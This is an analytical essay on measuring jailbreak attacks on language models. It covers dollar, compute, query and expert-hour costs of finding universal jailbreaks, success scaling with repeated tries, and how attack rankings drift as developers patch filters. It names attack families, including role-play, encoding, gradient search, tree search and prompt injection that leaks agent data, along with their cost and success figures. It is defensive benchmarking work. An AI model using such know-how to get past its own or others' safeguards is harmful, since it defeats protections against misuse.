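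Some jailbreaks can still be ranked without a budget, when one attack's options include all of another's. Comparing persuasion with encoding would require a common limit on something other than the text, such as the computation or money each attacker may use.

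## Rating attacks by the effort they take

Effort can be measured in dollars, hours or calls to a model, and these units are the same whichever chatbot an attacker is trying to jailbreak. The number of dollars, hours or calls an attack needs can still vary from target to target. For any scale based on effort, we therefore have to ask separately whether the unit and the measurements are independent of the target.

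### The price of a universal jailbreak

The most developed scale in dollars is FAR.AI's leaderboard, which appeared in July 2026. To build it, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 add something to the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Seventeen change its form by encoding it, translating it or turning it into an image, and the other six are follow-up messages. The blocks can combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers left out adaptive attacks, which would have cost too much to run at this scale.

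They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together by hand. The goals covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, each combination went through a funnel, separately for each model and domain:

- **Screening:** eight goals, of which at least half had to succeed.
- **Retest:** 24 different goals, with the same pass mark.
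- **Full test:** all 72 goals in the domain. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one domain:

| Target | From 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
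| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Each of the two exact prices is the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. This implies that the random search cost a total of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, so most of the difference in price comes from the number of jailbreaks found.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first one turns up:

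cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

In their model, the attacker screens each combination on eight goals and tests those that pass on the remaining 95 of 103 goals. If 10% pass, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination. If one combination in 50 is universal and an attempt costs 5 cents, the search costs about $44. The redundancy factor raises the estimate when the successes are near-copies, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas.

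This estimate puts Grok at $102 to $206 in the four domains where its safeguards broke, and Gemini at $307 to $581. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists Grok's cyber safeguards as its cheapest to break, at $24 per jailbreak, but by the search estimate they are the most expensive of the four.

The cost also depends on the attacker's method. Without the screening step, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. But the order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so their dollar figures are better evidence of which model is easier to break than of what a break would cost.

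The measured costs also depend on the developer's prices, which have nothing to do with safeguards. If a company halved its price per token, the measured cost of jailbreaking its model would also halve. The estimate leaves out the attacker's time and the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that it isn't a market price.

#### What the lower bounds mean

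When 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share that would work is probably small but may not be zero. If the share is p, the chance of no success is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so an attacker should expect to try at least about 330 combinations. Timm and colleagues convert a limit like this into a minimum cost of $14,200. They give the same figure for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust.

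The bound also applies only to a random search through these building blocks, so it is consistent with the jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that AI Frontiers mentions. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models, but the July edition appears to be the only one so far.

Errors by the automated judges probably make the models look harder to break than they are. In a sample that people also labelled, the judges missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. If those rates held for every combination, a combination would have to succeed on about 98% of goals to be credited with 75%. In biology the judges missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and fail the test. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models, but it can't be the whole reason, since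 the expert combinations produced ten on the older Grok 4.3.

#### Building blocks that carry over

The leaderboard ranks targets, but the random combinations also separate the effects of individual techniques more cleanly than most jailbreak studies do. Timm and colleagues measured each building block's lift, meaning the success rate of the combinations that include it minus the success rate of those that don't. Because the blocks were combined at random, a block's lift shows its average contribution rather than the quality of the blocks it usually appears with.

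The five blocks that the red-teamer favoured most relative to random selection all had a positive lift. Five that the red-teamer left out had almost no lift or a negative lift. So an expert who wasn't targeting a particular model could tell, to some extent, which blocks would help.

Timm and colleagues show three blocks that raised success rates consistently across the models and domains that were jailbroken, and three whose effect varied. They chose these six as illustrations, so we can't infer that half of all blocks have a consistent effect. We also don't know how any block would do on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because there were no universal jailbreaks of those models to analyse.

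Attackers' skill affected how much the targets differed more than how they ranked. Random combinations were 3.5 times as likely to produce a universal jailbreak on Grok as on Gemini, while expert combinations were only 1.7 times as likely. Across the ten model-domain pairs for these two targets, random and expert success rates followed nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

### Computation as a common axis

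Counting computation instead of dollars removes the developer's prices. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* uses a standard approximation for running a language model:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. An exchange of 300 tokens with a model of 8 billion parameters takes about 4.8 trillion operations. A fair total covers the operations of every model the attack uses, including any that write or judge prompts.

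*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation three techniques needed to succeed on half of 200 harmful goals. One used ready-made templates, one was automated rewriting and one was gradient search. The table gives the costs for seven of the nine models that faced all three, in trillions of operations:

| Target | Templates | Automated rewriting | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
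| Tulu 3 8B, after its first training stage | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Templates took the least effort on all nine models, and gradient search never took less effort than rewriting. By success rate on the same runs, the attacks ranked less consistently across models. With ten queries, templates beat rewriting 90% to 79% on the final Tulu model but lost 86% to 98% on Qwen3 4B.

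This is the most stable order of techniques in any of the studies that measure effort, partly because the techniques differ so much in effort per step. Gradient search tries 128 candidate strings at each step, whereas a template needs one reply. A technique that takes 20 times as much effort per step takes less effort overall only if it needs less than a twentieth as many steps. Effort can therefore put techniques in a stable order even when their effectiveness varies, if their effort per step differs enough. Templates and rewriting are closer in effort, and testing a few more targets might reverse their order. The limit of ten queries also restricted gradient search, which normally runs for hundreds of steps.

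The gaps between attacks varied widely across models. Gradient search took 2.4 times as much effort as templates on Qwen2.5 0.5B and almost 20 times as much on the final Tulu model. The order of the targets also changed with the attack. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B slightly harder to break with templates or rewriting but easier to break with gradient search, which had never reached 50% on the original model. *Risk Under Pressure* suggests that the training used attacks in ordinary language and so didn't cover the strings that gradient search finds.

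The number of FLOPs an attack takes also depends on the size of the target model. Gradient search took 20 times as many FLOPs against the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5B version. But the 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters, so the same number of search steps would have taken roughly 15 times as many FLOPs even if the model were no more resistant.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four kinds of attack on a FLOPs axis: gradient-style optimisation, rewriting with feedback, choosing the best of many samples, and genetic search. They fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's results. A curve of this type rises quickly and then levels off:

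S(C) = S_max × (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

Here C is the computation spent, S_max is the ceiling and C₀ sets how fast the attack approaches it. Ranking attacks by S_max can therefore give a different order from ranking them by C₀. Suppose attack A has a ceiling of 60% and a C₀ of 10 trillion operations, while attack B has a ceiling of 90% and a C₀ of 50 trillion. After 10 trillion operations, A has reached 38% and B 16%. After 100 trillion, A has reached 60% and B 78%.

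The study found that prompting-based attacks tended to use computation most efficiently across several model families. This agrees with the order in *Risk Under Pressure*, though a tendency doesn't establish that the order holds for every family. The goal also mattered, with misinformation typically easier to obtain than other kinds of harmful content.

Computation is a poor measure of effort for attackers who don't have to search for a working prompt. As the *N-gram* paper points out, a list of jailbreaks copied from the internet would count as an attack that uses zero FLOPs. The paper plays this down because developers are likely to patch published prompts. But some well-known automated attacks also start from prepared text, and their FLOP counts leave out the work of preparing it.

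### Calls to the target

He and colleagues object to measuring effort in FLOPs because nobody outside the companies knows how much computation a closed model uses. Computation run on the attacker's own computer also doesn't carry the same risk as computation run on the target, where repeated harmful requests may get an account suspended. They count calls to the target instead, since every attack requires them and anyone can count them.

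Their tests gave each technique up to 100 calls per goal. These are the average numbers used, with 100 recorded for any goal that never succeeded:

| Technique | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss (two sizes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested task | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 and 7.1 |
| Tree search | 16.2 | 10.9 | 27.5 | 61.2 and 85.7 |
| Random resampling | 27.4 | 23.0 | 64.2 | 37.2 and 60.9 |
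| Automated rewriting | 28.5 | 32.8 | 29.2 | 69.5 and 78.8 |
| Template mutation | 30.8 | 27.1 | 88.1 | 77.2 and 88.7 |

The nested task needs the fewest calls on all five targets. The order of the other attacks varies by target. Tree search needs fewer calls than random resampling on both Llama models and GPT-4o, but more on both of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

Some of that reversal depends on how the average treats failures. On the more resistant gpt-oss model, tree search succeeded on 22.5% of goals and resampling on 71%. Among the goals each method broke, tree search averaged about 36 calls and resampling about 45. But tree search's average covers far fewer goals, and those may have been the easy ones.

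The nested task needs so few calls to the target partly because it first calls its own attacking model repeatedly. Automated rewriting needs more calls to the target but far fewer to the attacking model. Among the techniques that use an attacking model, He and colleagues found none that needed the fewest calls to both models at every success level.

If one attack needs no more target calls or attacker calls than another, and fewer of at least one, it takes less effort however the two kinds of call are weighted. Otherwise the ranking depends on the weights. If X needs three target calls and 40 attacker calls, and Y needs 30 and 20, then X takes less effort whenever a target call counts for more than about three-quarters of an attacker call. The weight of a target call depends on the target, because each call takes more effort when the provider quickly suspends accounts. The number of attacker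 calls needed also depends on how capable the attacking model is, as Panfilov and colleagues' results imply.

The average effort per success also depends on when the attacker gives up. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), another version of Franco's study, reports that about half of tree search's successes came at the first step (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1). By the third step, new successes were far fewer. An attacker who stops early and moves on to another goal would spend much less effort per success than one who searches to the end.

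### How success grows with repeated tries

If success followed a known curve, a researcher could test an attack with 100 tries and predict the result of 10,000. For random resampling, several studies have proposed a power law. With ν as a constant, the share of goals still unbroken after N tries would be proportional to:

N^(−ν)

With ν = 0.3, every tenfold increase in tries would halve the unbroken share. A fixed ν would be a convenient rating because one value would apply to any number of tries.

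The average over many goals can follow a power law even though no single goal does. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. The average of this chance across goals falls more slowly because the easy goals are usually achieved first, leaving mostly hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2025 that the average becomes a power law if enough goals have a p close to zero. So ν depends on the mix of goals as well as on the attack and the target.

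*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that ν is constant. In Biroli's model, each goal sits behind a barrier, and the chance of success falls exponentially with the barrier's height. If the heights roughly follow a bell curve, there are fewer extremely hard goals than a power law requires, and ν keeps rising as N grows. Extending a power law fitted at small budgets would then underestimate how often an attacker who makes many attempts succeeds. Biroli fitted the barrier model to results from up to 100 altered versions of each prompt on small open-weight models, and used it to predict results for 10,000.

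*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that injecting adversarial text changes the growth of success from slow and polynomial to exponential. Biroli argues that a switch to exponential growth at large N could instead come from the limited number of goals in a test set. Once only the hardest goal is left, the curve follows (1 − p)^N for that goal.

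The spread of the barriers matters as much for rating attacks as their average. Biroli's fitted values imply that a goal of median difficulty takes about 16 tries on Llama 3.1 8B and 22 on Qwen2.5 3B, so Llama looks easier to break. They also imply that a goal harder than 90% of the others takes roughly 180 tries on Llama and 44 on Qwen, which makes Llama look harder. Which model ranks as harder therefore depends on whether "broken" means half the goals or nearly all of them.

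Biroli adjusted the amount of random noise for each language model to keep jailbreak rates in a similar range, so these numbers aren't ratings of one fixed attack. Most of the experiments added the noise inside the model, which an outside attacker can't do, but the same pattern held for changes to the text. The theoretical model doesn't cover attacks that learn from earlier replies, such as automated rewriting.

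### Hours of expert work

Skilled labour may be an attacker's scarcest resource, and neither FLOPs nor calls measure it. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, reported how long the institute's experts needed to find universal jailbreaks, using figures from around the second half of 2025. Over six months, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

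FAR.AI's summary of the talk doesn't name the models behind these times, but they show that effort depends strongly on the target and the type of harm. A model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

The expert-hour is a less stable unit than the dollar or the FLOP. It depends on who the experts are, what tools they have and what they learned from earlier targets. Davies stresses that attackers improve along with defences, so an hour of a specialist's time in 2026 probably achieves more than an hour in 2024. If experts become twice as fast while a model becomes twice as hard to break, the number of expert-hours needed to break it will stay the same.

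Search times are also noisy. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work. If a single search ends after 7 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average search time runs from about 2 hours to more than 270. A rating in hours would need several independent searches per target, which is expensive when each requires a specialist.

We also can't convert these hours into FAR.AI's dollars, because the two sources define a universal jailbreak differently. Davies defines it as a method that consistently produces harmful and accurate information through a process requiring many exchanges with the model. FAR.AI requires a method to succeed on 75% of separate requests, and it didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

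### Two rating schemes

Computer security has long combined different kinds of effort into one score. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, rates an attack by its "attack potential". The evaluator gives it points for five factors and adds them up:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day or less) | 19 (more than six months) |
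| Expertise | 0 (none) | 8 (several kinds of expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (closely guarded secrets) |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-built tools) |

A total below 10 means that a basic attacker could carry out the attack, and a total of 25 or more means that even a highly capable attacker could not. A high score is better for the defender because it means the attack is hard to carry out.

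The table converts different kinds of effort into points on one scale, whereas He and colleagues give no way to convert between their two counts. For instance, an attack gets 7 points for needing up to two months and another 7 for needing sensitive information about the product. These point values are the same for every product, but each score applies to an attack on a specific product, because the time and knowledge required depend on that product's defences. The Common Criteria therefore combine a target-independent unit with the pair view.

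The time bands would need changing for jailbreaks. An expert who breaks a public chatbot with ordinary equipment and no inside knowledge scores 6 points for expertise and 0 for everything else, whether the work takes 10 minutes or 7 hours. The score would therefore not reflect the improvement that Davies reported.

A rating also has to specify whose effort it counts. Finding a jailbreak may take a specialist a week, while copying it from a forum takes a minute. The smart card version of the scheme gives separate points for discovering an attack and for repeating it. A jailbreak rating could do the same, and the score for repeating an attack would drop sharply once someone published the prompt.

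0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a score called JEF to rate a tactic rather than an attack on one product. The score is higher if the tactic defeats a larger share of the listed vendors and models, works for several harmful subjects, and produces good answers. It doesn't include the attacker's time, money or skill. A high JEF score is bad for defenders, whereas a high attack potential is good for them.

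One attack might take a specialist three weeks and defeat every model on the list, while another takes two minutes and defeats only one. The three-week attack would have a much higher JEF score if the answers were equally good. Under the Common Criteria, the two-minute attack would be the more pressing problem for the one product it breaks, and would have no rating for the others.

JEF assumes that defeating one listed model is equivalent to defeating another, and that the list represents the models people use. Like any score pooled over targets, a JEF score can change when the list changes. A Common Criteria rating doesn't depend on such a list, but each new product needs its own evaluation.

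## How rankings shift as models are patched and replaced

Any rating of a jailbreak, by strength or by effort, reflects the models available when it was tested. Developers keep updating their filters and replacing their models, so a ranking may not hold unless these changes affect all techniques about equally.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose a company releases four versions of a chatbot, and a researcher tries the same three techniques on each. The table gives invented log-odds of success, followed by the success rates:

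| Technique | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 1.0 (73%) | 0.0 (50%) | −3.0 (5%) | 0.0 (50%) |
| Persuasion | 0.5 (62%) | −0.5 (38%) | −0.5 (38%) | −0.5 (38%) |
| Encoding | 0.0 (50%) | −1.0 (27%) | −1.0 (27%) | −1.0 (27%) |

Version 2 has better safety training. Every technique loses 1.0 in log-odds, so their order and the gaps between them stay the same. In the Rasch model, only the target's robustness θ changes, rising by 1.0.

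Before releasing version 3, the company trains a filter on role-play attacks. Role-play loses another 3.0 and falls from first place to last, while the other two techniques work as well as before. Psychologists call this parameter drift, a change in one item's difficulty relative to the others. A higher θ can't explain the new ranking, because θ affects every attack equally.

Version 4 is a new model, and the company forgets to carry over the role-play patch, so role-play returns to first place. A researcher who tested only versions 2 and 4 would get identical results and not learn that the patch had been added and then lost.

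### What repeated tests have found

In the JailMeter study, Huang and colleagues ran 11 techniques on 12 models, four from the Llama series and eight from the GPT series. Success rates were lower overall on the more recently released models, most clearly within a single family.

Small models sometimes resisted complicated attacks better than large ones only because they couldn't follow the instructions, not because of safety training. A small model can therefore look like a safety improvement on a larger, older one. A general decline in attack success also doesn't show whether the techniques kept the same ranking. The decline could come from better training against all of them, as in version 2, or from patches against one technique after another.

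The expert effort needed for a jailbreak has risen too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in that effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. This is probably the same comparison that Davies described as a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

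In early 2024, Chu, Liu and colleagues repeated some of the 17 techniques in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024) on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. After OpenAI switched the GPT-3.5 service to a newer version of the model on 16 February, hand-written role-play prompts and most of the encoding attacks largely stopped working. Template mutation, automated rewriting and tree search stayed fairly stable, so they moved up the ranking.

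GPT-4 serves as a rough control, because OpenAI didn't switch its version during the test. Its results barely changed, apart from small declines for one role-play text and one encoding. If the February drop had come from a change in the judge or the procedure, GPT-4's results should have dropped too.

Weaknesses can also return in newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that one-shot persuasion hardly worked on Fable 5 but worked again on Fable 5.1. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 blocked the biological jailbreaks that experts had found on Grok 4.3, but had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

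Detecting such reversals requires comparing more than two versions per model family. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) studied a related problem, the gap between how often models write working code and how often they write secure code. In the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap narrowed from the first version to the newest but widened at some point in between. Comparing only those two versions would have missed the widening, which appeared when each model had 50 attempts at a task but not when it had one.

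#### How much changes by chance

Rankings shift somewhat even when the safety training stays the same. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on 12 models. Only 4.7% of the prompts worked at least nine times in ten on every model. A prompt that worked reliably on one model carried over to another with the same training recipe about 61% of the time. The rate fell most when the second model started from a different base model, the version before any safety training.

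A new release can therefore change the rank of many prompts even without a patch. Complete reversals were rare, however. Only about 0.2% of prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on another with the same recipe. If a well-known prompt's success rate falls that far from one release to the next, a patch or a change in training is a more likely cause than chance.

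### How a patch works

A developer first has to find out about the attack, through its own monitoring, public forums or outside researchers. AI Frontiers argues that developers can't find enough weaknesses alone and need good channels for outside reports. The developer then collects successful prompts, has a language model write many similar ones, and retrains a filter on these, along with harmless requests so that it learns what to let through.

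*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well such a patch blocks variants of an attack. The study used six techniques against three models, each behind an input filter. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each technique, and a language model turned these into 1,000 imitations per technique. Retraining the filter on the imitations cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same form, and more than 15-fold for variants the filter had not seen, such as a different cipher. The retrained filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

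A patch that matches wording mostly weakens particular prompts, while a retrained filter can weaken a whole technique. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns for blocking the attacks, using one example of each technique. These patterns cut the success rate of the original forms by a factor of more than 15, but they did much worse than the retrained filter on altered forms.

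It is less clear how much a patch made for a real incident blocks beyond the original exploit. According to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after its shutdown with an updated classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the specific exploit in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one exploit, and ranking techniques would require the same figure for altered forms of it.

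#### Filters that nobody updates

A fixed filter becomes less effective because attackers write new prompts. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of prompts and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

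In this experiment the target stayed the same and the attacks changed. "Role-play" in December 2023 covered different texts from "role-play" in February, so a technique can become stronger against an unchanged detector. However, the experiment measured how many attacks the detector missed, not how many would have succeeded against a model. Most of the jailbreak prompts also come from a simulation of what people might have used, in which Piet and colleagues took 76 prompts from a public website and sampled ten a day, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes.

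Weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, even though the detector labelled its own new training data. Both figures are for a setting where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining worked because the popular prompts changed slowly. The self-trained detector was noticeably worse when it started with one week of human labels instead of a month.

The retrained detector missed most attacks of kinds that were not in its training data. Among prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught 10% of those from genetic search and 14% of those from gradient search. Regular patching can therefore change how techniques rank by suppressing the familiar ones and barely affecting the others. A second detector, which tested whether a suspicious prompt also worked for other harmful requests, caught 51% of the genetic search prompts and 79% of the gradient search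 prompts.

#### How quickly patches arrive

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches its filters and model every 24 hours by training them on jailbreaks collected from its output filters, the internet and a bounty programme. If the estimated risk still rises towards a set limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, risk reached the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough.

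On this schedule, a prompt could lose most of its effectiveness before a researcher finished testing it on a second company's model. But the 24-hour cycle is an assumption, and it is more realistic for filters than for models. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the latest attacks. An attack that evades the filters in a way they can't easily be trained to recognise may keep working until the company releases its next model.

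### Old prompts and old techniques

If patches work mainly on examples that developers have seen, exact published prompts should lose effectiveness faster than the techniques behind them. For their leaderboard, Timm and colleagues adapted most of the published attacks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched widely shared wording while the underlying mechanism still worked. They didn't compare the adapted prompts with the originals.

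Peng and colleagues come closest to such a test. Suppose a technique succeeds on 40% of goals before the patch. A 240-fold cut lowers the success rate of the form the filter has seen to 0.17%, and a 15-fold cut lowers that of the altered form to 2.7%. The log-odds of success fall by about 6.0 for the first and 3.2 for the second. The drop is almost twice as large for the form the filter has seen, but the technique as a whole also becomes much weaker. The altered forms were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could keep revising them against the new filter might recover some of the loss.

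The results on GPT-3.5 fit the same pattern, since the fixed texts became much less effective while the techniques that write new prompts remained effective. Luo and Han's fixed personas, which had stopped working on newer models, also fit. But automated rewriting and tree search also get feedback and many tries at each goal, which may matter more than the novelty of their wording.

Some old prompts have kept working. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent reads, here to make it leak private data. The 20 best templates, several of them public since at least 2023, succeeded in 5% to 15% of all runs, and some worked unaltered on almost one in three models. These were the best of a larger collection, so they don't represent the typical old prompt. Developers may also have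 trained their models to refuse harmful requests in these templates without training them to ignore the same templates in a web page.

The evidence therefore supports the claim as a tendency, with exceptions. A proper test would run one technique's published prompts and newly written prompts for the same technique on several successive versions of a model, with the same number of tries for each set. If the claim is right, the gap between their success rates should widen after publication.

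### Why first results tend to be too high

Researchers usually publish a technique because it works on current models, so its first reported success rate is likely to overstate how well it will work later. Part of the overstatement is luck. Suppose 100 teams each invent a technique with a true success rate of 40%, test it on 50 goals, and publish only if it succeeds on at least half. About ten teams will publish, with an average reported rate of about 52%. If someone repeats their tests with new goals, the average will fall to about 40%, even if the model hasn't been patched.

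A larger test would reduce the luck, but it wouldn't remove the effect of choosing techniques that happen to suit one target. A technique's lead over the others on its first target combines its general strength with its technique-target interaction. If both vary along bell curves and the test is precise, then on average:

expected lead on a new target = lead on the first target × V_T / (V_T + V_I)

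As before, V_T is the variance between techniques and V_I is the variance of the interaction. If V_I is twice V_T, a technique that beats the average by 1.5 in log-odds on its first target should beat it by only about 0.5 on another. The expected drop is largest for the techniques with the best first results.

A technique can also appear to decline because the judge changed. Huang and colleagues found that some techniques did far worse than their original papers had reported, especially those that reword the request, split it up or repeatedly optimise it. They attribute the drop to earlier judges, which had counted replies to a distorted version of the request as successes. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, simply switching from keyword matching to the rubric moved translation from first place to last. Someone comparing an old keyword score with a new rubric score might wrongly conclude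 that developers had patched the technique.

Published attacks don't all fade, though. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 of them, checked the new versions against the success rates in the original papers, and ran them on ten models. Twenty of the attacks reached a success rate of at least 50% on six or more models, and 13 reached at least 70% on six or more. This is good evidence that many published techniques work well on models other than their first target. The attacks may still have become somewhat less effective, since one that first scored 95% could lose 40 points and still pass the 50% mark.

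Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. They would first rerun the attack with new goals, keeping the original model and judge, to remove the effect of luck. They would then replace the judge, and finally the model. The drop in success rate at each step would measure the effect of one cause. This is feasible for open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy, but developers often withdraw old versions of closed models.

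### What exam boards do about ageing questions

Exam boards have a similar problem when they reuse questions. When candidates share a question, later candidates can answer it without the ability it was meant to test, so it becomes easier relative to the other questions. Psychologists call this item exposure. A jailbreak is exposed when a developer sees it and trains against it.

Replacing the whole test makes the old and new scores impossible to compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies by an average of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in an earlier release. The models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed, so the smaller figure isn't evidence that models had become more robust.

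#### Anchors and re-estimation

Exam boards therefore repeat some questions, called anchor items, from one test to the next and use them to link the two tests' scales. They also re-estimate each anchor's difficulty and drop the anchor from the link if its difficulty has drifted.

Without this check, a researcher could misread the effect of the patch on the invented chatbot. Suppose the researcher sets the average strength of the three techniques to zero for each version. Between versions 2 and 3, the average log-odds fall by 1.0, all because of the role-play patch. On this scale, the target appears 1.0 more robust, role-play 2.0 weaker, and persuasion and encoding each 1.0 stronger. Using persuasion and encoding as anchors instead correctly shows that the target's robustness stayed the same and role-play alone dropped by 3.0.

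The data alone can't show a researcher which techniques to trust as anchors. A patch that weakened role-play by 3.0 gives the same results as a general improvement of 3.0 combined with new, offsetting weaknesses to persuasion and encoding. A shift is more believable if most of a dozen anchors of different kinds share it. If the anchors were all role-play texts, a patch against role-play would make them all unreliable at once.

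Small changes are also hard to detect. With one try on each of ten targets, the standard error of an attack's estimated strength was at best about 0.63. Two such estimates would have to differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × 0.63, or about 1.7, to show drift with 95% confidence. With 20 tries per target, a difference of about 0.4 would be enough.

#### Keeping test attacks private

Anchors last longer if nobody can train against them. MLCommons withholds its exact prompts, templates and code to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. It publishes the attack categories, scoring rules and judges' error rates, and gives authorised auditors and trusted researchers controlled access to the rest. One member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

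Keeping anchors secret works best for open-weight models, which testers can run on their own computers. Testing a closed service sends every prompt to the developer. Under the patching cycle that Clymer and colleagues describe, a successful test prompt could enter the training data within a day. To keep anchors private for closed models, the developer would therefore have to agree to keep test traffic out of training, and testers would need some way to check that it does.

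Testers can also look for signs that a model has been exposed to jailbreaks. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe replies with jailbreaks than without them. Maple and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that these models may react to the typical features of a jailbreak rather than the harmful request inside it. A tester could check by putting a harmless request into the same jailbreak. If the model refuses it there but answers it on its own, the model has probably learned to recognise the jailbreak.

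Adaptive testing makes exposure worse because it reuses the most informative items. Exam boards limit how often any one question can appear, which makes the test slightly less efficient. A bank of jailbreaks would need the same limit, along with many variants of each technique, so that testers could replace an exposed variant with another of known strength.

#### Retired attacks and dated scores

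Once an attack stops working, testers should remove it from the set used to score targets, since it no longer helps tell robust targets from weak ones. They should still run it occasionally, because new models can bring old weaknesses back.

An open-weight model doesn't change, so a researcher can test an attack written in 2027 on the same models that faced the attacks of 2024. Exam boards can't do the equivalent, because last year's candidates no longer have the same knowledge. Results from this fixed reference panel are directly comparable, and later patches can't alter them. The old attacks may still be at an unfair disadvantage if the panel's developers trained the models against them, since the new attacks didn't exist yet.

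A fixed panel also becomes less relevant as people move to newer models, so each score needs a date and the name of its panel. When testers introduce a new panel, they can run the same attacks on both. If the strengths differ only by a constant, allowing for random variation, testers can convert the old scores to the new scale by adding that constant. If some techniques have become stronger or weaker relative to the others, testers have to publish new strengths for them and keep the old ones as a record of the earlier panel.
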